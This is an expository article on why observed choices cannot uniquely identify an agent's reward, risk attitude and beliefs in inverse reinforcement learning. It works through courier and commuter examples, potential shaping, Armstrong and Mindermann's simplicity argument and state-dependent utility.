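# Why observed choices cannot separate trade-off weights, risk attitude and beliefs in inverse reinforcement learning

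## How preferences are inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse method estimates the reward function from the behaviour. This is useful when people can demonstrate a task more easily than they can define success at it, or when the preferences themselves are of interest. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) cite Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. Barnes and colleagues used data from 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the estimate improved route quality by 16 to 24 per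 cent. Economists have worked on much the same problem since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice.

A choice rarely has only one explanation. Someone who takes the slow, safe road may put a heavy weight on avoiding danger, dislike uncertainty about the total outcome, or think accidents are more common than they are. The standard method, described next, cannot fully determine an agent's preferences even when the observer already knows the agent's beliefs and attitude to risk.

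### A courier with two roads

For example, a courier makes one delivery after another and starts each in one of two states, on time or late. In either state, the courier has two actions, taking the highway or taking the lane. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. The courier starts the next delivery on time with probability 3/4 after taking the highway and 1/4 after taking the lane. The states, actions and transition probabilities together make up the environment.

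| State | Action | Money | Danger | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Highway | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| On time | Lane | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Late | Highway | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Late | Lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Money and danger are features, the measurable aspects of an outcome. A delivery that starts on time pays 4, and taking the highway adds 3 because the courier can fit in an extra parcel. The reward is a weighted sum of the features. This courier's trade-off weights are 1 for money and −2 for danger, so an on-time highway run, with money of 7 and danger of 1, is worth 7 − 2 = 5.

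Later rewards count for less than present ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor, β. Here β is 1/2, which keeps the arithmetic simple but makes the courier very impatient. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards along one sequence of events. If the courier takes the highway on time, then the lane on time, then the highway late, the return is 5 + ½·4 + ¼·1 = 7.25.

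A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is the most that watching the courier can reveal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, as observations accumulate, the share of visits to a state on which the agent takes an action converges to the policy's probability for that action. The same kind of counting recovers the transition probabilities. We can therefore ignore the problem of small samples and ask what someone who knows the policy perfectly could conclude about the reward.

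### The inverse problem

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem in its modern form: given observations of an agent's optimal behaviour, find the reward function it is optimising. They first characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and found so many that it is hard to tell which one the agent is optimising.

Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition in a few lines for rewards that depend only on the current state. The present reward is then the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. In every state, the policy's action must therefore lead to next states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition because every state then has zero value and all actions tie. Cao and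 colleagues point out a similar problem when rewards depend on the action: assigning any positive reward to the observed action in each state, and zero to the rest, makes the observed behaviour optimal.

One response is to look for a policy that performs about as well as the expert's, without having to identify the expert's reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then a policy's expected return is the same weighted sum of its expected discounted feature totals (for example, how much money and danger it accumulates on average, with later amounts discounted). Two policies with matching totals therefore have the same expected return whatever the weights are. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this fact to build an algorithm that performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may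 never recover that reward. This may be enough for someone training a robot, but it doesn't determine what the expert cares about.

### Agents that choose better actions more often

Real people do not take the best action every time, and a model that gives zero probability to a mistake breaks down at the first one. Most current work therefore uses a soft-max model, in which the agent takes better actions more often and every action sometimes. Write $r(s,a)$ for the reward of action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s'|s,a)$ for the probability that state $s'$ comes next. The value of an action, $Q$, is its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

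$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

The policy turns these values into probabilities, and the value of a state, $V$, is a smoothed version of the value of its best action:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}, \qquad V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$$

The number σ sets how noisy the choices are. When σ is near zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and when σ is very large, it picks nearly at random. For the courier, let σ ≈ 1.44, so that each extra unit of value doubles the odds of an action. Solving the equations gives values of 9.32 for the highway and 7.32 for the lane when the courier is on time, and 5.32 and 3.32 when the courier is late. The highway's value is 2 higher in both states, so the odds of taking it are four to one, and the courier takes it 80 per cent of the time in each.

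Two different models of the agent lead to the soft-max formula. In the economists' model, the agent always takes the best action, but each action's appeal includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer does not. The formula holds if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. In the machine-learning model, there are no shocks, and the agent earns a bonus for being unpredictable, measured by the entropy of its choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with matching scales the two models produce the same policy from the same reward, and so the same distribution of observed states and actions. An observer therefore could not determine which model is correct from any amount of such data.

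These two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict exactly the same behaviour in the data at hand. The equivalence is mostly harmless here because both assign the agent the same reward.

To estimate trade-off weights in this model, an algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and solves for the soft-max policy. It then compares the feature totals expected under that policy with the demonstrator's totals, and adjusts the weights until the two match. Rawat and Rust show that this procedure is maximum likelihood estimation.

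The sum over $s'$ in the equation for $Q$ involves two assumptions about the agent. The first is that the agent is risk-neutral, because the sum is a plain average. Such an agent values a certain 5 exactly as much as an even chance of 0 or 10. The second is that the agent has correct beliefs, because the sum uses the true probabilities. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. Neither is safe to assume about people, and an observer who wrongly does so can infer a badly wrong reward. We assume both for now, and also that β and σ are known.

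### Why many rewards give one policy

The reward is still not unique. Pick any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and build a new reward by adding β times the expected next $h$ and subtracting the present $h$:

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

Potential shaping adds $\beta h(s') - h(s)$ to the reward for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$. Ng and colleagues introduced it in 1999 to give learning algorithms hints without changing what they should learn. The first step adds $\beta h(s_1) - h(s_0)$. The second, discounted once, adds $\beta^2 h(s_2) - \beta h(s_1)$, which cancels the $\beta h(s_1)$ from the first step. Every later term cancels in the same way, so the whole return changes by $-h(s_0)$. The agent is already in $s_0$ when it chooses, so no action can affect that amount, and the policy stays the same.

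This follows from the soft-max equations. Suppose the new state values are $V(s) - h(s)$. Substituting them and $r_h$ into the equation for $Q$ cancels the terms in $h(s')$ and leaves $Q(s,a) - h(s)$. Every action in a state therefore loses the same amount, so the common factor $e^{-h(s)/\sigma}$ cancels in the soft-max formula and the policy is unchanged. The state values come out as $V(s) - h(s)$, as assumed, and Kang completes the proof by showing that the equations have only one solution.

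In the courier example, a potential of 4 for being on time and 0 for being late gives a discounted expected next potential of ½ · ¾ · 4 = 1.5 after the highway and ½ · ¼ · 4 = 0.5 after the lane.

| State | Action | Old reward | Add expected next potential | Subtract present potential | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Highway | 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| On time | Lane | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
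| Late | Highway | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Late | Lane | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The new reward no longer depends on lateness. Both states now have the same value, so future rewards don't affect the choice between the roads. The highway's immediate reward is higher by 2, so the odds of choosing it are again four to one.

The problem is worse for trade-off weights. The new reward is 2 × danger plus a constant ½, and the constant doesn't affect choices. The same policy therefore fits a courier who likes money and dislikes danger (weights 1 and −2) and one who is indifferent to money and enjoys danger (weights 0 and 2). It also fits one who likes money and is indifferent to danger (weights ½ and 0). Any pair of weights fits if the danger weight equals 2 minus four times the money weight. The match is exact here because the numbers were chosen to make it so, and with other features the weights can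 be unique. But assuming that reward is a weighted sum of features does not guarantee unique weights.

A reward function is partially identified when the data narrow it to a set of candidates but not to a single one. In this environment, a courier who always takes the highway has an expected return 4 higher than one who always takes the lane, under every reward in the tables above and every pair of weights on the line. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves more generally that behaviour determines the difference in expected return between any two policies, provided the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same.

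Observing the agent in a second, suitably different environment can separate some of the candidates. Suppose roadworks make both roads equally likely to get the courier there on time. The money-lover's lead for the highway shrinks to 1, while the danger-lover's stays at 2. The money-lover now takes the highway 67 per cent of the time, and the danger-lover still takes it 80 per cent.

### The exact set of candidates

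Potential shaping might be only one source of ambiguity among several. For soft-max agents with rewards of the form $r(s,a)$ it is the only one, and the reason takes two lines. Take logarithms in the soft-max formula: $\sigma \log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Substitute the definition of $Q$ and rearrange:

$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

Every reward that generates the policy must have this form, with its own state values in place of $V$. Cao and colleagues also prove the converse. For any policy that gives every action nonzero probability, replacing $V$ with any numbers $v(s)$ gives exactly one reward, which generates that policy and has $v$ as its state values. The candidate rewards therefore correspond one to one with the possible value functions, and behaviour in a single environment provides no information about which value function is correct.

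Counting gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves $n$ of the reward's numbers undetermined, one for each state. The courier's reward has four numbers and the policy supplies two, so two remain undetermined.

Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the reward $\sigma \log \pi(a|s)$, a scaled logarithm of the policy, which fits any behaviour of this kind. An agent with this reward values every state at exactly zero, because the probabilities in each state sum to one and the logarithm of one is zero. Future states therefore don't affect its decisions, and applying the soft-max formula to the reward returns the policy. For the courier, the rewards are −0.32 for the highway and −2.32 for the lane, whether or not the courier is late. This reward doesn't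 explain the courier's motives, because it only restates what the courier does. It still fits the data as well as the true reward does, so goodness of fit cannot be the reason for preferring one candidate to another.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this classification. They treat a behavioural model, the observer's assumption about how preferences produce behaviour, as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. Two rewards are indistinguishable under a model if the function returns the same policy for both. The soft-max model above leaves exactly the same ambiguity as Boltzmann rationality, which applies the soft-max formula to the values of an optimal agent. The ambiguity is much larger if the observer assumes strict optimality. The states can then have any values, and the rewards can be any that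 make the optimal actions in each state attain its value and all other actions fall short. These rewards can rank two non-optimal policies differently, whereas under the soft-max models all the rewards that fit the observed policy rank all policies in the environment the same way.

The reward can also depend on the next state. Suppose that taking the highway while on time is worth 6 if the courier stays on time and 2 if the courier ends up late. With a ¾ chance of staying on time, the average is ¾ · 6 + ¼ · 2 = 5, so the policy is the same as it would be with a guaranteed reward of 5. Skalse and Abate call replacing the 5 with 6 and 2 in this way S′-redistribution. It leaves the policy unchanged only because the model assumes the agent is risk-neutral; a risk-averse agent would care about the spread between 6 and 2. Skalse and Abate note that most work on inverse reinforcement learning makes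 this assumption, although people are often sensitive to risk.

Even the scale of the rewards depends on a convention, because doubling both σ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore fix σ at 1 and measure rewards in those units, so a danger weight of −2 for the courier describes danger relative to the noise in the courier's choices.

### The same problem in econometrics

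Economists had reached this point earlier. In 1987 John Rust, who later co-wrote the 2026 survey, modelled the decision to replace or keep an ageing bus engine as a dynamic discrete choice with Gumbel shocks. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that choice probabilities determine the reward only up to potential shaping, and Kang credits the result to them as well as to Cao and colleagues.

Econometricians usually address this by choosing one action in each state, called the anchor action, and assuming its reward is known. In the bus model, that action is replacing the engine. The policy leaves exactly one number per state undetermined, so fixing the anchor's reward lets the modeller compute every other reward. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict the preferences a model can represent. Rawat and Rust think it is far from harmless, because a model with a wrong anchor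 still fits the behaviour perfectly, but its rewards are false and its predictions for new circumstances may fail.

The courier example suggests that each side is partly right. If we set the lane's worth to zero in both states, which looks like a natural convention, the highway comes out worth 2 in both, and we get the danger-lover again. These values are a valid way to write down the policy, and they even rank policies correctly in the old environment. But reporting them as the courier's preferences, or using them to predict what happens after the roadworks, requires some independent reason to think the lane is worth the same whether the courier is on time or late.

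According to Rawat and Rust, economists and machine-learning researchers now share nearly the same model and the same identification problem, and differ mainly in how they handle it. Economists want predictions for untried policies, so they rely on anchors and on reward formulas with few parameters. Machine-learning researchers more often want an agent that performs well, and many of their algorithms simply use a rule to select one reward from the set that fits the observed choices.

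The analysis so far has taken the agent's beliefs as given. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong identifying assumption. Without it, the observer in the courier example no longer knows how likely the courier thinks a late arrival is on each road, which adds four unknown probabilities to the four unknown rewards. If the discount factor is also unknown, the observer must infer nine numbers from the two that the policy supplies, not counting any that describe the courier's attitude to risk.

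## One choice that three explanations fit

A traveller can drive to work by a main road or a short cut. The main road always takes 30 minutes. The short cut takes 20 minutes when it is clear and 80 when it is blocked, which happens one morning in ten, so it averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26 minutes. The traveller takes the main road four mornings out of five. Someone who cared only about time, was risk-neutral and knew the true odds would usually take the short cut, so the traveller must differ from that person in at least one of these three ways.

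Perhaps the traveller also hates hold-ups for their own sake. If a hold-up is as bad as *k* extra minutes, the short cut is as bad, on average, as a journey of 26 + 0.1*k* minutes. That is more than 30 minutes whenever *k* is above 40.

Or perhaps only time matters, but long journeys are disproportionately bad. Suppose the penalty for a journey is the square of its length in minutes. The main road then has a penalty of 30² = 900, and the short cut has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 20² + 0.1 × 80² = 1,000, of which 640 comes from the rare 80-minute trip.

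The traveller may also be wrong about the odds. A traveller who believes the short cut is blocked with probability *b* expects it to take 20 + 60*b* minutes, which is more than 30 when *b* is above one in six.

### What each explanation holds fixed

All three are special cases of one formula. Write $T(x)$ for the minutes that outcome $x$ takes, and let $H(x)$ be 1 if there is a hold-up and 0 if not. Minutes are a loss, so the return is $-T(x) - k\,H(x)$. The traveller values road $a$ at

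$$W(a) = \sum_x q(x|a)\; U\big(-T(x) - k\,H(x)\big)$$

where $q$ gives the traveller's own probabilities and $U$ is a utility curve, a function applied to the return. Each explanation lets one of $k$, $U$ and $q$ vary and fixes the other two.

| Explanation | Weight on hold-ups | Utility curve | Beliefs | Favours the main road if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any *k* | Straight | True odds | *k* > 40 |
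| Curvature | 0 | Any increasing curve | True odds | *U*(−30) > 0.9 *U*(−20) + 0.1 *U*(−80) |
| Beliefs | 0 | Straight | Any *b* | *b* > 1/6 |

The weights explanation changes only the reward in the standard behavioural model from the courier example, while the curvature explanation leaves the reward alone and changes the attitude to risk. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies the second case, where the reward and transition probabilities are known and only the utility curve must be inferred. Even then, behaviour in one environment can fit two curves that assign very different values to other policies.

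Under the beliefs explanation, the traveller is sensible but misinformed. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) explains human error in general this way: an action that is poor in the real world may be nearly optimal in the world as the person believes it works. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) built a simulated agent that underestimates how likely its moves are to succeed, so it takes long detours around hazards it would probably never have hit. Its behaviour looks very much like that of an agent that dislikes risk.

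Counting mornings more carefully doesn't help, because the frequency is a single number and each explanation has a quantity that can be adjusted to match it. If the traveller's choices are as noisy as the courier's, four mornings in five again means a gap of 2 units between the roads. A hold-up weight of 60 and a believed chance of one in five each give exactly that gap (30 against 32 in both cases). The curve $U(G) = -G^2/50$ gives it too, with costs of 18 and 20.

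### Three further choices

Other choices can separate the three, provided the observer can offer them.

| Offer | Weights | Curvature | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 100 clear minutes, or a sure 80 minutes with a hold-up | 100 clear | 80 with a hold-up | 80 with a hold-up |
| A sure 30 minutes, or a lottery with a 90% chance of 20 and a 10% chance of 80, all clear driving | Lottery | Sure 30 | Lottery |
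| A ticket that costs 15 and pays 100 if something blocks the short cut | Declines | Declines | Buys |

When both journeys are certain, beliefs about the odds don't affect the choice, and the 80-minute journey is better on any curve where longer trips are worse. Only a separate dislike of hold-ups can make the traveller prefer the 100-minute one. In the weights explanation, the shorter journey counts as 80 + *k*, which is more than 120. The test assumes that a hold-up is just as unpleasant when the traveller expects it. If the traveller mainly hates the surprise, a scheduled hold-up may not bother them much, and the test could miss a dislike that keeps them off the short cut.

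The lottery has the short cut's travel times and true odds but no hold-ups. Its 80 minutes might be a long drive on an empty road. Without hold-ups, the weights traveller compares only 26 minutes with 30 and accepts. The traveller who was wrong about the short cut also accepts, because the announced odds replace the mistaken ones. The curvature traveller still faces 1,000 against 900 and refuses. The test works only if the traveller believes the announced odds and doesn't regard a long clear drive as a hold-up. Even then, a refusal shows that the traveller is averse to the risk but not that a utility curve is the cause, because someone who believes the chance is 10 per cent but treats it as 20 when choosing would also refuse.

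At the true odds the ticket is worth 10 on average, so it is a bad buy at 15. To someone who puts the chance of a block above one in six, it is worth more than 16.67. This assumes that the traveller values money linearly and equally whether or not there is a block. If a block leaves the traveller needing a taxi, so that money is then worth 1.6 times as much as usual, the ticket is just worth buying at the true odds. A utility curve over time and money together can have the same effect. Suppose a traveller has to use the short cut, counts each unit of money as half a minute, and squares the total minutes. The ticket cuts the expected square from 1,000 to about 821, so they buy it as insurance even though they know the odds. It is better to offer the ticket for a morning when the traveller is staying at home, although someone who thinks a block is likely but is cautious with money might still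 turn it down. The offer also mustn't change the traveller's belief, and a stranger selling tickets on a roadblock might well do that.

The explanations can also combine. Suppose a hold-up is as bad as 15 extra minutes and the traveller puts the chance of a block at 14 per cent. The short cut then averages the equivalent of 0.86 × 20 + 0.14 × 95 = 30.5 minutes, so the main road is slightly better. But all three tests come out negative, because this traveller takes the 80 minutes with a hold-up (equivalent to 95 minutes, against 100), accepts the lottery and declines the ticket, which is worth only 14 to them.

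A positive result can also mislead. Choosing the 100 clear minutes shows that *k* is above 20, but weights alone explain the original choice only if *k* is above 40. Offering 120 clear minutes would test whether it is, and a ticket price of 17 would test whether beliefs alone are enough. In practice an observer would vary the offers to find the traveller's limits, because a single yes or no doesn't measure how much each factor contributes.

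### Does the simplest explanation win?

Often nobody can run such tests, so the observer has only the behaviour. A common proposal is to use Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits it.

Simplicity does little to separate the traveller's three explanations. Each starts from the same plain time-saver and changes one thing, and it is hard to see why a hold-up weight of 60 should be simpler than a believed chance of one in five. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and raises the question of whether choosing by simplicity leads to good decisions. It also quotes a defence by Sterkenburg that draws on statistical learning theory and doesn't need to assume that the truth is simple. But learning theory is about predicting new data well, so it offers little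 help when the explanations make the same predictions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that favouring the simplest explanation would not identify the right one, even with a lifetime of behaviour instead of one commute.

They split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes everything that affects how the agent acts on its reward, such as beliefs, attitude to risk, forgetfulness and bias. In the traveller's case, the curvature and beliefs explanations share a reward that depends only on time but have different planners, while the weights explanation has a different reward and the standard planner. The observer knows the environment and the complete policy $\pi$, and a pair $(p, R)$ fits if $p(R) = \pi$.

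With no restriction on planners, every reward function fits every policy $\pi$, because some planner returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Observing choices in more environments doesn't help, since a planner can return the observed behaviour in those as well. The three tests above work only because they compare three particular explanations. A planner that ignores the reward and gives the traveller's answers would pass all of them.

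Paul Christiano had raised much the same difficulty in 2015. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and argued that working out what the person wants would still be an open problem. The table would predict the person's choices perfectly, including the mistakes, but it wouldn't show which choices were mistakes, and an assistant meant to do better than the person would need that information.

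### Why simplicity might pick the wrong pair

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then construct three pairs that fit any policy and reveal nothing about what the agent wants. Applied to the traveller, they are:

- a planner that always returns the traveller's actual policy, with a reward of zero for everything
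- a planner that takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the traveller does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what the traveller does and 0 for anything else

Their policies are deterministic, so here the traveller always takes the main road. The second pair resembles the courier's reward that only restated the policy.

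To see why these pairs are simple, start with the shortest program for any pair that fits. Running its planner on its reward produces the policy. A little more code turns the policy into one of the three pairs above. If that code is at most $c$ bits long, then

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\text{simplest pair that fits}) + c$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program. So each of the three is within $c$ bits of the simplest pair, whatever that turns out to be.

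The same choices also fit a planner and reward with reversed signs. The planner $-p$ treats every reward as its opposite, so $-p(R) = p(-R)$. If its reward is $-R$, the two minus signs cancel and it produces the original policy. It then describes a traveller who loves long journeys but systematically fails to choose them. This pair is almost as simple as the original and has exactly the opposite preferences.

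Both results assume a reasonable programming language, one in which steps such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number take little code. Some assumption like this is needed because one could always invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character name.

Simplicity favours a wrong pair over the right one only if the right pair is noticeably more complex than the simplest, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but don't prove. They point out that a realistic account of a person has to include how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people disagree about which choices are irrational, so such judgements seem to contain information that isn't in the behaviour.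 And after thousands of years of trying, nobody has found a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour.

### How strong the argument is

The conjecture is the weakest part. A true account of a person is surely complicated, but so is the person's behaviour, and the question is whether some other account is shorter. The shortest program for the behaviour might work out what the person wants and then apply their biases. The true pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they have to compute the behaviour first. The history of failed attempts doesn't rule this out, just as the unfinished search for simple laws in physics doesn't show that there are none.

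Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that the true pair contains information about bias. It determines both what a person does and how far each choice falls short of what the person wants, while a program for the behaviour only has to determine what the person does. The true pair must therefore take more code, unless some short rule derives the shortfalls from the behaviour. It is plausible that no such rule exists, but the argument doesn't prove it.

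The size of $c$ matters too. In the referees' reports published by NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, one referee objected that the constant in the submitted version could be large. The number of possible programs roughly doubles with each extra bit, so a large constant would count an enormous number of pairs as near the simplest. A standard simplicity prior also halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. If the true pair were the simplest and a degenerate one were 20 bits longer, the prior would make the true pair about a million times as probable. The same referee called the assumption about the true pair's complexity strong and unjustified, but found the authors' reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

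Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. One could count running time as well as length, but the planner that returns the policy runs about as fast as the policy. One could also require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which excludes the three pairs above. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a new pair could then combine two degenerate pairs, using one in some states and the other in the rest, to divide the complexity about equally between planner and reward.

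Physicists can also construct strange theories that match every observation, but *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay, argues that when two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. It does matter which preferences we attribute to a person. The traveller who hates long journeys and the one who loves them but plans badly take the same road every morning, but someone trying to help them would do opposite things for each. Even if the conjecture is false, this reversed pair alone makes simplicity an uncomfortable basis for helping people. At best, the explanation with the correct preferences would be a few bits simpler, and observing more of the person's choices could not increase that difference.

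### What to assume instead

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann think people already share many of them, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

Shah and colleagues tested how well rewards could be inferred with a few such assumptions. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids, some with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and trained a neural network to learn the planner and the rewards together. In one version the network started as a nearly optimal planner, which amounts to assuming that people are roughly competent. An ideal planner pursuing the inferred reward would collect, on average, about 86 per cent of the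 available true reward when the network started this way and about 3 per cent when it did not.

The version without the competent start nevertheless predicted behaviour better. For optimal demonstrators on new grids, it predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly, against 64 per cent for the version with that start. It also earned the same 3 per cent for every kind of demonstrator, which suggests that the inferred reward was unrelated to the behaviour and that the planner alone accounted for it. This is close to the first degenerate pair above, and training seems to have produced it without being designed to.

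Another option is to learn the planner from tasks where the observer already knows what the person wants. This version averaged about 90 per cent, compared with 80 for assuming noisy rationality and 67 for assuming perfect rationality. As Skalse and Abate note, Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about learning the reward and the behavioural model together from a single stream of data. Here the known rewards provide a second source. Both versions assume that people plan the same way across similar tasks. The traveller's three tests need the same assumption, since they are no use if the traveller's way of deciding changes with each offer. Shah and colleagues call the assumption strong, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

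## Trade-off weights or beliefs

If the traveller puts the chance of a block at *b* and a hold-up is as bad as *k* extra minutes, the short cut is on average as bad as a journey of

$$20 + b\,(60 + k)$$

minutes. The stake, 60 lost minutes plus *k*, and its probability, *b*, affect the choice only through their product. Taking the main road four mornings out of five implies a product of 12, but it doesn't determine either number. A believed chance of one in five and a hold-up weight of 60, which fitted equally well before, both give 12 (0.2 × 60 and 0.1 × 120). So does a traveller who expects a block on two mornings in five and rather enjoys sitting in one, since 0.4 × 30 is also 12.

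### Rescaling probabilities and utilities

The same problem arises in subjective expected utility, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. A person has their own probabilities for the possible states of the world and picks the option with the highest expected utility. A state here is something the person can't influence, such as whether the short cut is blocked this morning. Write $q(s)$ for the person's probability of state $s$, $f(s)$ for what option $f$ yields in that state, and $u(x,s)$ for the utility of outcome $x$ there. Then the value of the option is

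$$W(f) = \sum_s q(s)\,u(f(s),s) = \sum_s \frac{q(s)}{\lambda(s)}\cdot \lambda(s)\,u(f(s),s)$$

The second sum describes a person with different beliefs and utilities. We get it by dividing each state's probability by a factor $\lambda(s)$ and multiplying the utility in that state by the same factor. Every option keeps the same value, so no choice changes. The factors can be any positive numbers that leave the new probabilities adding up to one.

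For example, suppose one commuter overestimates the chance that the road is blocked. Another, a doctor, knows the true chance but minds losing time more on mornings when the road is blocked, perhaps because whatever blocks it also sends more patients to the emergency ward.

| | Blocked | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Commuter's probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Commuter's cost of a lost minute | 1 | 1 |
| Doctor's probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
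| Doctor's cost of a lost minute | 2 | 8/9 |
| Probability × cost, for either | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The factor is 2 for blocked mornings and 8/9 for clear ones. The two people agree about every possible offer that gives or takes away minutes depending on whether the road is blocked, so more choices of this kind can't tell them apart.

Leonard Savage in 1954, and Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963, nevertheless derived unique probabilities from choices by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. All the factors must then be equal, and since the probabilities add up to one, each factor must be 1. Betting odds then reveal beliefs. For example, someone who is only just willing to accept losing one minute if the road is clear in return for gaining four if it is blocked must think a clear road four times as likely.

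Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, illustrates the problem with a story adapted from letters between Savage and Aumann. A man is paralysed, and his wife thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he will recover within a year. She would value extra money more if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If money would be worth twice as much to her in that case, she bets like someone with state-independent utility who puts the chance of recovery at 18 per cent (0.1 × 2 / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1)).

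Her choices might satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and the theory would then produce a unique but wrong probability. The axioms can establish only that her choices fit *some* state-independent utility, not that her actual utility is independent of the state. Savage admitted the problem was serious, but wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Some theorists think there is no problem to solve. They treat the probabilities as a convenient way to represent choices, one that predicts the wife's bets perfectly whether or not it matches what she thinks. Tsakas replies that people want to know beliefs for reasons besides predicting choices. An investor asks a property expert what house prices will do to decide how to invest, and doesn't much care whether the expert will buy a house. Beliefs also matter in the example of the commuter and the doctor, because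 an accurate traffic report would change the commuter's route but tell the doctor nothing new.

### Any beliefs fit some reward

In the courier's problem, actions affect which state comes next, and what is at stake is the value of the future states. Rearranging the soft-max equations earlier gave all the rewards that fit a policy when the observer knows the transition probabilities. The same formula works for any beliefs at all. Take a policy π that gives every action nonzero probability, let $p$ be whatever the agent believes about the next state, and choose any number $V(s)$ for each state. Then set

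$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

We can check that this reward produces the policy by adding the discounted expected next value to it. The last term cancels, leaving $Q(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s) + V(s)$, so $e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma} = \pi(a|s)\,e^{V(s)/\sigma}$. The policy's probabilities add up to one, so summing over actions gives $e^{V(s)/\sigma}$. The value of the state is therefore indeed $V(s)$, and the soft-max formula returns $\pi(a|s)$. This argument does not use the true transition probabilities.

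So for any beliefs the agent might hold and any choice of $V$, some reward explains the behaviour. An observer who allows any reward therefore learns nothing about the agent's beliefs, however long they watch. When $V$ is zero, the belief term disappears, and the scaled logarithm of the policy is a reward that explains the behaviour under all possible beliefs.

The formula also gives the exact change in reward that compensates for a change in beliefs. If the beliefs change from $p$ to $p'$, the policy stays the same when the new reward is

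$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} \big[p(s'|s,a) - p'(s'|s,a)\big]\,V(s')$$

Suppose the courier swaps the two roads' probabilities by mistake, and believes that the next delivery starts on time with probability 1/4 after the highway and 3/4 after the lane. For the original courier, being on time is worth 4 more than being late. The mistake therefore lowers the highway's expected future value by ½ × ½ × 4 = 1 and raises the lane's by 1. To keep the policy the same, the highway's reward has to go up by 1 and the lane's down by 1.

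| State | Action | Money | Reward with correct beliefs | Reward with reversed beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Highway | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| On time | Lane | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Late | Highway | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Late | Lane | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The last column is the money minus 1, and subtracting a constant doesn't affect choices. A courier who cares only about money but mixes up the roads behaves exactly like one who knows the roads and has a danger weight of −2. Both take the highway 80 per cent of the time.

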